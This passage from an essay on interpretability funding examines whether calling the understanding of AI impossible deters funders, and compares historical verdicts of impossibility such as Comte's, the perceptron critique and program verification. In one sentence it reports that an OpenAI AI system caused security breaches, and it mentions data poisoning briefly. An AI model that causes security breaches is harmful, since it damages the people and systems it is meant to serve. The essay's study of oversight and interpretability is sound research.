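The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the US military, has made a similar choice about a different problem. Attackers can make a model misbehave by planting a few files in its training data. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers, calls it "likely intractable" to guarantee that data collected from the whole internet is clean. DARPA therefore asks instead for models that can withstand some bad data, and for tests that detect its effects.

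### What funders have paid for

DARPA funded research on explaining AI through its explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme supported several teams, including one led by Charles River Analytics under a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* said that AI systems were less effective because of their "current inability to explain their decisions and actions to human users". Gunning's (2017) slides from the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, called machine-learning models opaque and listed questions a user would want to ask one, such as "Why did you do that?" and "How do I correct an error?" These questions are about tracing outputs and changing the system, and don't require a complete explanation of a network.

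In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave much the same reason for spending more. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the plan describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as poorly understood. According to the defence news site Breaking Defense, the plan adds that developers often can't explain a specific output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan calls for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

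DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced that programme, AI Forge, in June 2026. DARPA told universities to expect several awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, for projects lasting up to a year. Interpretability is one of the programme's three areas and accounts for five of its 15 research challenges. Two of those five go beyond interpretability in the usual sense. One is to find the cause of a failure without access to the model's internals, and the other is to judge the scientific work that AI systems produce. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

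A week after the Action Plan came out, the UK government launched its Alignment Project with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The project funds research on making AI systems reliably act as people intend, including work on interpretability. OpenAI later contributed about £5.6 million, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), and Microsoft and others also helped to raise the total. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the project, says that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Interpretability's share was probably much smaller, because the grants also went to mathematicians, economists and others. The institute says it runs the project because, without such research, future systems might operate "in ways we cannot fully understand or control".

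Some philanthropic money goes through the same project. The UK government's page for *The Alignment Project* lists Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among its backers, along with companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

The largest sums have come from private investors. In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, the interpretability company Goodfire raised $50 million from investors led by Menlo Ventures and including Anthropic. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, a Menlo investor calls AI models "notoriously nondeterministic black boxes", and Dario Amodei describes mechanistic interpretability as "among the best bets" for making them understandable. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says everyone at the company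 "took a chance on what some would call impossible ambition".

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were rushing to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches.

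### Ignorance as a reason to pay

All these funders treat ignorance of how AI works as a reason to spend money. This counts against the idea that admitting ignorance drives funders away. It also fits the expected-value calculation, because understanding AI becomes more valuable when people rely on systems that nobody understands.

But funders tend to explain their decisions publicly only when they fund something. A foundation that rejected interpretability as hopeless would be unlikely to announce it. Goodfire's announcements are also advertisements, so its investors are unlikely to express doubts in them.

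The funders also say that AI is not currently understood, but none claims that understanding it is impossible. Their statements therefore show how funders respond to a lack of understanding, but not how they would respond if they thought it was permanent. Researchers asking for money seem to think the difference matters. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the US government that interpretability would be harder than creating AI but that research had shown it to be "achievable and essential". McGrath is Goodfire's chief scientist, so he had a direct interest in making the goal sound achievable. The Action Plan came out four months later, but there is no evidence that this reassurance affected it.

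Not understanding AI can also be a reason not to fund it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2021 warning by a national commission that Congress won't fund AI systems that seem unreliable or unpredictable. The federation uses this warning to argue for interpretability research. A government that wants to use AI but doesn't trust it has an extra reason to fund research into how it works.

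A funder might also withhold money because it thinks the work is finished. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and it later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. When pressed, one of the firm's partners conceded that it was untrue. A funder who believed the claim would have had as little reason to support interpretability research as one who thought the problem could not be solved.

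### A tenth of a percent of what?

The story of Andreessen Horowitz's claim comes from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in early 2025 there was about one person working on interpretability for every 1,000 working to make AI more capable, or 0.1 percent as many. Their guess for funding is lower, with interpretability receiving 0.01 percent as much as work on making AI more capable. They say these figures are guesses and don't describe a method.

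If both numbers are right, interpretability research gets about a tenth as much money per person as capabilities research. That is believable, because training large models requires enormous numbers of expensive chips.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as making AI more capable. Rob Wiblin, the podcast host who interviewed Nanda, put the number of mechanistic interpretability researchers in the hundreds. If there were 300, the 0.1 percent figure would imply that 300,000 people were working on making AI more capable. This seems high for researchers alone, but less so if it includes the people who make chips and build data centres. If interpretability received 0.01 percent of funding, a single $50 million investment in Goodfire would equal its entire share of a $500 billion total. The funding figure could easily be several times too low, and it predates AI Forge, the Alignment Project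 and both Goodfire investments.

Even if the true figure were ten times higher, interpretability would receive very little compared with capabilities, but the comparison doesn't show why. Companies fund more capable AI because they expect to sell it, and spending on a small research field would be tiny by comparison whatever people believed about its prospects.

People who are pessimistic about interpretability can still want it funded, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. They guess that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to tackle the big problems in AI, and they find it hard to see it catching up at its current pace. Yet about ten years ago they told a major foundation to spend $1 billion on interpretability if it could find a way to, and they would still give that advice. They thought that established scientists could move into the field and that a foundation could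 easily tell good work from bad. The foundation did not spend the money, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say what reason it gave, if any.

### Why a field might be short of money

If interpretability has had too little money, pessimism is only one possible cause. DARPA says its research challenges are "underfunded and under-explored" because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. In the invented example, success was worth $10 billion to the world. A company that could turn only 1 percent of this into profit would gain $100 million. Even if the company was certain the goal was possible and gave the programme a 20 percent chance of success, its expected return would be $20 million, less than the $50 million cost. The company would refuse to fund the programme, and an observer might mistake this for pessimism.

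DARPA's explanation has the advantage that DARPA talked to the companies. Eight leading AI developers attended the January 2026 workshop at which participants agreed on the challenges. But DARPA's claim covers control and robustness as well as interpretability, and it helps justify a government programme. Interpretability already has some commercial uses. Amodei points out in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that lenders can't use opaque models for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire also suggests that a company will pay far more for interpretability when it urgently needs to know why its own systems misbehaved.

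A shortage of researchers could also keep spending low, because funders can't spend money well if few people can do the work. Recent calls for applications give little sign of such a shortage. The Alignment Project's first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*), so it could fund only about one in 13. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute to AI Forge. But neither number is specific to interpretability, and some applicants may have lacked good ideas. Any shortage may itself be a result of earlier pessimism, if students stayed away after hearing that the field was hopeless.

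A final possible explanation is that the field is young. Mechanistic interpretability had only a handful of researchers until a few years ago, and public agencies can take years to set up a programme. AI Forge, for example, was announced almost a year after the Action Plan recommended it. This explanation is weaker for interpretability in the broad sense, since researchers were extracting rules from neural networks in the 1990s and DARPA was funding research on explaining AI systems by 2017.

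The recent growth in funding suggests that investors, at least, are not strongly pessimistic. In August 2025, Potts wrote that interpretability researchers were used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. That December, Google DeepMind published its reasons for turning away from complete reverse-engineering. Two months later, Goodfire raised three times as much as in its first large round. Scepticism may have kept some investors away, and Goodfire might otherwise have raised even more, but it evidently needed to persuade only a few people.

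### How to tell the causes apart

The Alignment Project's records would be a good place to look for an effect of pessimism. The project invited its first applications in 2025, before DeepMind's December announcement, and planned a second round for summer 2026. Researchers could compare reviewers' scores for interpretability proposals in each round, using proposals on other alignment topics to allow for general changes in standards. If DeepMind's announcement discouraged reviewers, scores should be lower in the second round for interpretability proposals, especially those that aim to explain whole models, but not for proposals on other topics.

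The proposals' scores would be better evidence than the number of grants. If each round had 100 interpretability proposals, and the project funded ten in the first and six in the second, the drop could easily be chance. Even a clear fall in scores would be hard to interpret, because the announcement could have changed which researchers applied and what they proposed.

An experiment could avoid this problem by keeping the proposals the same. Reviewers from public agencies, foundations and venture capital firms would each read ten proposals, two of them on interpretability, and divide $50 million among them. They would also read a short expert opinion on interpretability. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would read that its goal is extremely hard to achieve, and the other half would read that it is impossible. They would then estimate each project's chance of success and what success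 would be worth.

Reviewers should also be free to leave some of the money unspent. If reviewers who read "impossible" gave less to interpretability and more to the other eight proposals, the claim would have redirected funding. If they left that money unspent, the claim would have reduced total funding, which would support premise 4 more strongly.

The experimenters could test the other explanations by randomly varying more details. They could tell some reviewers that a successful method would be profitable and others that it would be free for anyone to use. If weak commercial return is the main obstacle, this difference should affect the venture capitalists much more than the public agencies. They could also vary the number of qualified teams available. The age of the field would be harder to disguise, because reviewers who knew the subject would notice a two-year-old method described as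 twenty years old.

At least some of the reviewers would have to be awarding real money, since people may be more willing to back a long shot when no money is at stake. A foundation could arrange this by promising to follow the decisions of a few reviewers chosen by lottery. It would then have to avoid harming applicants with a false expert opinion. It could do this by using real statements from experts who disagree and showing both to the chosen reviewers before they make a final decision.

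## Past verdicts of impossibility, overturned and upheld

A funder who asks an expert whether a goal is attainable needs to know how far to trust a "no". According to premise 6, verdicts of impossibility have often been wrong. People who argue this usually tell stories about confident experts whom later discoveries proved wrong. One of the best-known stories is about the stars.

### What the stars are made of

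In 1835, the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could hope to learn the shapes, distances, sizes and movements of the stars, but would never find a way to study their chemical composition. Hearnshaw (2010), in *Auguste Comte's Blunder*, thinks the mistake excusable. Comte evidently believed that the stars were too far away to visit and test, and it didn't occur to him that their light might carry the information. The American Institute of Physics' *Comte's Bad Prediction* quotes the passage, which starts from the idea that astronomers can only look at the stars. He was right about that, but he underestimated how much they could learn that way.

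Joseph Fraunhofer had already published the first clue. In 1814 and 1823, he spread the light of the Sun and some bright stars into spectra and found patterns of lines that differed from star to star but shared some lines. In 1859, Gustav Kirchhoff matched dark lines in sunlight to the bright lines that sodium produces in a laboratory, and concluded that the Sun contains sodium. By 1864, William Huggins and William Miller had described the spectra of about 50 stars. They reported nine elements in the star Aldebaran, four of them mistakenly.

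Comte's verdict therefore lasted less than 30 years on the question of which elements stars contain. Astronomers could not work out how much of each there was until the 1940s, because they first needed atomic theory, better instruments and years of laboratory measurements. Nothing in Hearnshaw's history suggests that Comte delayed any of this. Physicists went on studying the light from sparks and flames after 1835, and Comte had no control over their jobs or equipment.

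In her 1925 doctoral thesis at Harvard, Cecilia Payne estimated the amounts of 18 elements in the stars and found that hydrogen and helium were far more abundant than the rest. Henry Norris Russell, a leading astronomer who reviewed her work, wrote to her that so much hydrogen was "clearly impossible". She then cast doubt on her own finding, possibly on Russell's advice, as Hearnshaw says. Russell came to accept her conclusion four years later.

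### What Minsky and Papert proved

The closest precedent for today's argument about AI is a dispute over an early neural network, the perceptron. In 1958, the US Office of Naval Research announced that it was paying for the machine, designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In a demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right.

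Marvin Minsky of MIT, who had attended high school with Rosenblatt, became the machine's leading critic. He favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The main source for what follows is Olazaran's thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), for which he interviewed people on both sides.

The first perceptron had a "retina" of 400 light sensors. Each of its 512 association units received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. An output unit took a weighted sum of the association units' signals and fired if the sum exceeded a threshold. Training changed only the weights in this sum, which is why people call the perceptron a single-layer network.

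Such a network can't do some very simple things. Suppose that an output unit receives two inputs directly, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, and should fire when exactly one input is on. It must stay silent when both are off, so $\theta \ge 0$. It must fire for either input alone, so $w_1 > \theta$ and $w_2 > \theta$. But then

$$w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta \ge \theta,$$

and the unit also fires when both inputs are on, which is wrong. No amount of training can help.

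This task, called exclusive-or, is the parity rule for a form with two questions. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit takes input from the entire retina. They thought this defeated the machine's purpose, which was to combine many small, local observations.

They also studied connectedness, which means whether a drawing is all in one piece. Imagine three parallel lines, so long that no association unit can see both ends. At each end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom one. If both strokes go up or both go down, one line is left over and the drawing is in two pieces. If one goes up and the other down, everything is joined. Let $L_{\text{up}}$ and $L_{\text{down}}$ be the total contribution of the units that see the left end, $R_{\text{up}}$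 and $R_{\text{down}}$ the same for the right, and $M$ the contribution of all the others. A perceptron that fires only for connected drawings needs

$$L_{\text{up}} + M + R_{\text{up}} \le \theta, \qquad L_{\text{down}} + M + R_{\text{up}} > \theta, \qquad L_{\text{up}} + M + R_{\text{down}} > \theta.$$

Adding the last two inequalities and subtracting the first gives $L_{\text{down}} + M + R_{\text{down}} > \theta$. So the perceptron also fires when both strokes go down, although that drawing is in two pieces.

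Having the units take input from scattered points instead of a small patch doesn't solve the problem. Minsky and Papert found that on a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would each need input from many hundreds of points.

These proofs still stand, but Rosenblatt's side disputed their importance. Rosenblatt had often acknowledged the problem with connectedness, and his colleague David Block pointed out in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. Since Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, Block didn't think a machine with the same weakness had failed.

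### What they only conjectured

One hidden unit, added between the inputs and the output, is enough to compute exclusive-or. In one such network, both inputs have weight 1, the output unit's threshold is 0.5, and the hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, adding −2 to the output unit's total. That total is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when only one is on, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are on, so the output unit fires only when exactly one input is on.

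Researchers knew in the 1960s that networks with hidden layers could do more than single-layer ones, but they didn't know how to train them. Rosenblatt had proved that his training procedure would teach a single-layer perceptron any task it was capable of, but nobody had an equally good procedure for deeper networks.

Minsky and Papert reported an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", referring to multilayer networks, but they did not prove it. They called explaining or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and allowed that someone might find a powerful theorem about learning in such networks. Taken literally, they were inviting more research, though in discouraging terms.

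In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed what deeper networks could learn with back-propagation, a method that several people had developed independently. It calculates how a small change to each weight in every layer would affect the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers train today's language models this way. Back-propagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, so Minsky and Papert had some reason to doubt that his theorem would carry over to deeper networks, but they were wrong to expect that nothing useful would come of those networks without such a guarantee.

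### Who lost money, and when

In Olazaran's chronology, neural-network research was in trouble several years before the book came out. This doesn't fit well with the common story, repeated in IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026), that the critique triggered the first "AI winter", a long break in the research during which funding fell.

By the mid-1960s, Bernard Widrow's group had begun moving from neural networks to antennas and other signal-processing problems, where its methods worked better. At the Stanford Research Institute, money for a neural-network project ran out in 1966, and the team turned to building Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic methods. Charles Rosen, who led the team, recalled that persuading ARPA (now DARPA) to pay for the robot took up to two years, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons.

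Rosenblatt carried on, but he couldn't get money for the large machine he wanted. Marvin Denicoff, then at ONR, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared, and thought this was because Rosenblatt wasn't promising a large practical benefit. Funding for American science also began to grow more slowly around 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget restricted research without a clear military use. Richard O'Brien, a senior colleague at Cornell, blamed the amendment for the loss of grants he estimated at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That amount is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures, and Olazaran couldn't establish when the cuts happened.

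None of this clears Minsky and Papert, because Minsky had been making the same case at conferences since the late 1950s. Early neural-network researchers told Olazaran that Minsky's arguments had already done much damage by the mid-1960s. Minsky had also consulted for the SRI group a couple of times, and the group hired one of his students after it gave up perceptrons. Minsky and Papert also wanted to influence funding. Papert wrote in 1988 that they were driven partly by seeing money and effort "dissipated" on misguided practical uses of neural networks.

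After 1969, the book seems to have discouraged most of the researchers who were left. Minsky told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". He also gave a more flattering reason for the lack of new work, that the book had solved all the easy problems and left students nothing to do. Papert later complained that AI researchers had treated the book as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do. A few people worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s. One of them, Stephen Grossberg, remembered Minsky and Papert's influence with some bitterness.

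The verdict probably slowed the field, but nobody has measured by how much. Olazaran relies mainly on interviews and published recollections, and has no yearly record of budgets. Researchers also lacked a training method and fast computers, so they would have struggled even with enthusiastic funders. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the technology of the time.

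Olazaran also follows a school of sociology that holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so he was always likely to conclude that the proofs hadn't settled this one. But his evidence about when each group left doesn't depend on that view. He later argued that the rise of symbolic AI, which gained from having no serious rival, led to the belief that the whole approach had to be abandoned.

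This episode supports premise 4 better than anything in the recent history of interpretability, because a pessimistic judgement about neural networks coincided with a withdrawal of people and money. But much of that effort went to symbolic AI, which people at the time had reason to consider the better investment.

### Proving that software works

In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H to check whether D will stop, and then does the opposite of what H predicts. H's output for D would be wrong, so H can't exist. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs compute.

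Turing and Rice showed only that no single method for checking software works on every program. People can still prove individual programs correct. For example, anyone can prove that a program that counts down from ten will stop, and programmers can choose to write programs that are easy to reason about.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made a different argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the best-known attack on program verification (proving programs correct). They said that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading the proof, explaining it to colleagues, finding other proofs and using the result elsewhere. They argued that nobody would do this with formal proofs about programs, which are too long and tedious, and concluded that verification was "bound to fail". Their abstract is much milder and calls verification "difficult to justify and manage",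 so a reader could have taken the paper to mean either that verification was impossible or that it was difficult.

Pomerantz (1979), a manager in business computing, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* that the paper's practical value to him was to explain why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The argument about AI predicts this kind of effect, although Pomerantz doesn't say that he had ever planned to look for such proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote in to disagree with the paper. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said it had offered a false choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted.

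Two later proofs would have surprised both kinds of pessimist. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France built CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a computer-checked proof that the translation preserves the source code's meaning. In 2009, a team in Australia finished a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof took around 20 person-years.

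A reader's comment under Lipton (2019), *A Polemical Overreach?*, describes a test in which researchers fed randomly generated programs to many compilers, including CompCert. They found errors in every compiler, but none in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, thinks the 1979 paper was too pessimistic, given CompCert and seL4, but right to doubt that success with toy programs would carry over easily to real systems.

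The pessimists were partly right. Lipton quotes the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis as saying that verification of large software systems is "still a rarity". *Discussion About Proving Again* (Lipton, 2022) summarises the old paper's negative result as "Proving Programs is Hard", a much safer claim than that verification was bound to fail. Lipton also complains that later papers on proof methods either cite the old paper critically or ignore it, so it seems not to have put specialists off for long. The 30 years between the paper and the seL4 proof are weak evidence that it delayed verification, because computers and proof-checking software had to improve first.

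### Quantum computers and noise

In the 1990s, physicists raised a similar objection to quantum computers. These machines store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 that a slight disturbance may spoil. An ordinary computer can guard against errors by keeping several copies of its data, but a theorem from 1982 shows that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Measuring a qubit to check for errors can also destroy its information. In 1996, the physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond called a large quantum computer the experimenter's nightmare.

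Peter Shor had by then found a way round the theorem. His 1995 method spreads the information in one qubit across nine, without copying it, and then measures only whether certain qubits agree with each other. The answers reveal where an error is but nothing about the stored information. Other researchers soon proved that if the error rate of the individual parts, $p$, is below some threshold $p_{\text{th}}$, adding more qubits can make the whole as reliable as anyone wants. In one common design of size $d$, the error rate of the protected qubit is roughly

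$$p_L \approx A\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2},$$

where $A$ is a constant. If $p$ is half the threshold, increasing $d$ from 3 to 5 halves the error rate. If $p$ is twice the threshold, the same change doubles it, and the extra qubits do harm. In 2024, Google's researchers reported a device below the threshold, on which each step from 3 to 5 to 7 cut the error rate by slightly more than half.

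There is little sign that the objection held the field back. Theorists learned from it exactly what they had to solve, and Shor solved it within about a year of making quantum computers famous with a fast method for factoring numbers. The experimenters worried about practice as well as principle, and their practical worry was more accurate, because building hardware good enough to benefit from large codes took nearly 30 years.

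### Verdicts that held

In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, which would do work forever without a source of energy, or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including dividing any angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass. The academicians had seen many failed attempts and wanted to spend their time on something else. They had no proof that trisection was impossible, and physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, but the academicians turned out to be right about all four problems.

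The ban on perpetual motion also became a tool. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot considered an ideal engine that can run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold place to a hot one. If any other engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, restore all the heat and still have work to spare, which would be perpetual motion. So no engine can beat the ideal one. In modern terms, the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is at most

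$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}},$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 450 and 300 kelvins can convert at most a third of the heat. Engineers could now tell how much room for improvement they had, and thermodynamics grew out of this reasoning.

Pierre Wantzel settled the trisection problem in 1837. A ruler and compass can construct only lengths that one can calculate with ordinary arithmetic and square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60 degrees requires the length $x = \cos 20^\circ$, which satisfies

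$$8x^3 - 6x - 1 = 0,$$

and Wantzel showed that square roots aren't enough to solve such an equation. The result is narrow, since a ruler with two marks on it is enough to trisect any angle.

Geometers wasted much more effort on trying to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. In a familiar form, it states that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it. As De Millo and colleagues recount, great mathematicians from Ptolemy to Legendre tried to derive it from Euclid's other assumptions, but their elegant proofs were wrong. No valid proof is possible. In the 1820s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky instead assumed that the postulate was false and worked out the resulting geometry. Albert Einstein later used geometries of this general kind to describe gravity. For nearly 2,000 years, people had treated an impossible task as only hard. The argument about AI leaves out this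 kind of mistake, which can also use up whole careers.

David Hilbert made a mistake of this kind about mathematics. In the 1920s, he hoped to express all of mathematics in a formal system and prove, by elementary reasoning, that it would never lead to a contradiction. In September 1930, he told an audience in Königsberg, "We must know, we will know." A day earlier, in the same city, the logician Kurt Gödel had announced a result that undermined the plan. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent, has rules simple enough to check and includes enough arithmetic, it can neither prove nor disprove some statements, and it can't prove its own consistency. The University of Seville's *Comte and Hilbert* calls the two men's errors symmetrical, because Comte declared knowledge unattainable shortly before others attained it, while Hilbert did the reverse.

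Some of Hilbert's followers continued his work. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that arithmetic is consistent by using one assumption from outside arithmetic, and his methods became the basis of a field called proof theory. Turing was answering another of Hilbert's questions, whether a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. To show that none could, he first had to define such a procedure exactly, and his definition became a foundation of computer science.

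### Earthquakes

In the 1997 *Science* paper *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted*, Robert Geller and three colleagues argued that it was effectively impossible to predict the place, size and time of a large earthquake a few days ahead. No theorem rules out such predictions, but whether a small slip grows into a large earthquake seems to depend on details of the fault that nobody can measure, and a century of searching had produced no reliable warning sign.

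The record since then has given little reason to disagree. The usual counterexample is from 1975, when Chinese officials evacuated much of Haicheng just before a large earthquake. They had noticed a burst of small tremors, which don't occur before most large earthquakes. The next year, officials gave no warning before an earthquake in Tangshan that killed at least 240,000 people. American seismologists expected a moderate earthquake at Parkfield in California by 1993 and surrounded the fault with instruments. The earthquake came in 2004, and the instruments recorded no clear sign beforehand.

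Many seismologists now estimate the chance of an earthquake over several decades, which helps engineers decide how strong buildings should be. Others run networks that detect an earthquake once it has started and give people farther away a few seconds' notice. Both save lives without predicting individual earthquakes. A new kind of measurement could still overturn the verdict that such prediction is impossible, as spectra overturned Comte's.

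### A problem that people called hard

The Riemann hypothesis is a famous problem that experts consider extremely hard but not impossible, and public failures haven't driven people away from it. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies tight limits on how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. Hilbert included it in his list of important problems in 1900. One public failure came in 1945, when, according to De Millo and colleagues, Hans Rademacher thought he had solved it and Time magazine announced his result. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof.

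On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The problem, the Riemann hypothesis, had attracted researchers for 167 years. This fits the theory that people will work on something very hard if it matters enough to them, but fame and prize money also helped. Number theorists could also make progress along the way by proving what would follow if the hypothesis were true. This case doesn't show how many of them would have left if a respected colleague had called it unprovable.

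The proof also bears on the 1979 argument about software. De Millo and colleagues had thought that nobody could gain confidence from a formal proof too long to read. This one has 17 million lines, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, following several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Computer-checked proofs still depend on a social process, because people have to agree that the checks are sound, but nobody has to read every line.

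### How often such verdicts are wrong

The cases look different when one separates theorems from other kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Outcome | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will learn what stars are made of | Practical, no proof | Overturned | None visible |
| Stars can't be mostly hydrogen | Physical judgement, no proof | Overturned | Payne doubted her own result |
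| Single-layer perceptrons can't compute parity from local views | Theorem | Stands | Contributed to a loss of interest in all neural networks |
| Deeper networks are a dead end | Conjecture | Overturned | Probably slowed the field |
| No program can decide whether every program stops | Theorem | Stands | Helped found computer science |
| Program verification is bound to fail | Practical, no proof | Partly overturned | Put off at least one manager |
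| Noise will defeat quantum computers | Practical, partly based on a theorem | Outflanked | Little visible, may have helped |
| Perpetual motion is impossible | Physical law | Stands | Helped found thermodynamics |
| Ruler and compass can't trisect every angle | Theorem | Stands | Gave mathematicians a reason to stop trying |
| Hilbert's programme can't succeed as planned | Theorem | Stands | Led to new work in logic |
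| Nobody can predict earthquakes days ahead | Practical, no proof | Stands so far | Moved effort to hazard estimates and warnings |
| The Riemann hypothesis is very hard to prove | Difficulty claim | Proved | Kept its researchers |

The theorems and the physical law in the table have all held, while most of the practical verdicts and conjectures have turned out to be wrong. We can't infer from this that most unproved verdicts are wrong, because people remember these cases for their outcomes. Comte's sentence is famous because he was mistaken, and hardly anyone would quote him if he had instead predicted that nobody would ever visit the centre of the Sun.

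An example with invented numbers shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose experts declare 1,000 things impossible and are wrong about 50 of them, or 5 percent. Suppose also that people still tell the story of 80 percent of the wrong verdicts but only 2 percent of the right ones. They will then remember 40 wrong verdicts and 19 right ones, and someone who counts the stories will think that experts are wrong 68 percent of the time. The effect will be similar whenever people remember wrong verdicts much better than right ones.

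There is a weaker bias in the other direction. If a mistaken verdict persuades everyone to stop working on a problem, nobody will discover the mistake, and historians will count the verdict as correct. The verdict against deeper neural networks was overturned because a few people kept working on them.

To get a fair estimate, researchers would have to collect the verdicts before knowing how they turned out. They might take every article in a set of journals from 1950 to 1980 and pick out each statement that something can't be done. One group would record each author's exact claim and reasons, without looking up later events. A second group would find out what had happened by a fixed date. This group would have to leave many practical verdicts open, because even repeated failures don't prove that something is impossible.

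The researchers would also need claims from the same journals that something was hard but possible. Some of those goals would turn out to be impossible, like a proof of the parallel postulate, and counting only the pessimists' mistakes would leave them out. To find out whether the verdicts slowed research, they could measure how the number of people working on each problem changed after it was called impossible, and compare that with the change for similar problems that nobody had called impossible. No one appears to have done such a study, so many examples support premise 6, but the error rate is unknown.

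### From a narrow proof to a broad verdict

In several of these cases, people started with a correct proof and dropped one of its conditions. The perceptron theorems apply to networks with one trainable layer and units that each take input from only a small part of the image. Turing's theorem applies only to a method that must work for every program. The theorem against copying quantum states does not rule out spreading one state across several qubits. Each condition sounds like a technicality next to the conclusion, so it is easy to repeat the conclusion without it. People with a stake in the outcome may also be glad to leave the condition out, as supporters of symbolic AI were in the 1970s.

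A useful way to test a claim of impossibility is to ask what change would get around it, and whether people would still have what they wanted. Adding a hidden layer to a perceptron gets around the limits Minsky and Papert proved, and the result is still a machine that learns from examples. A perpetual-motion machine would no longer violate the law of energy conservation if it were given fuel, but it would then be an ordinary engine, and the aim was to run without fuel.

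The check helps a listener see which part of a claim to doubt. Someone who concludes from the theorems about short, exact explanations of AI that nobody can understand AI has left out the conditions "short" and "exact", and the history of perceptrons is a good reason to restore them. The check doesn't guarantee that getting around a proven limit will be easy. Researchers knew for decades that hidden layers would help before they could train them well. It also doesn't help with verdicts that rest on no proof, such as the one on earthquakes, where the best evidence is a long record of failure.

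## What hopeless messages do in climate and health communication

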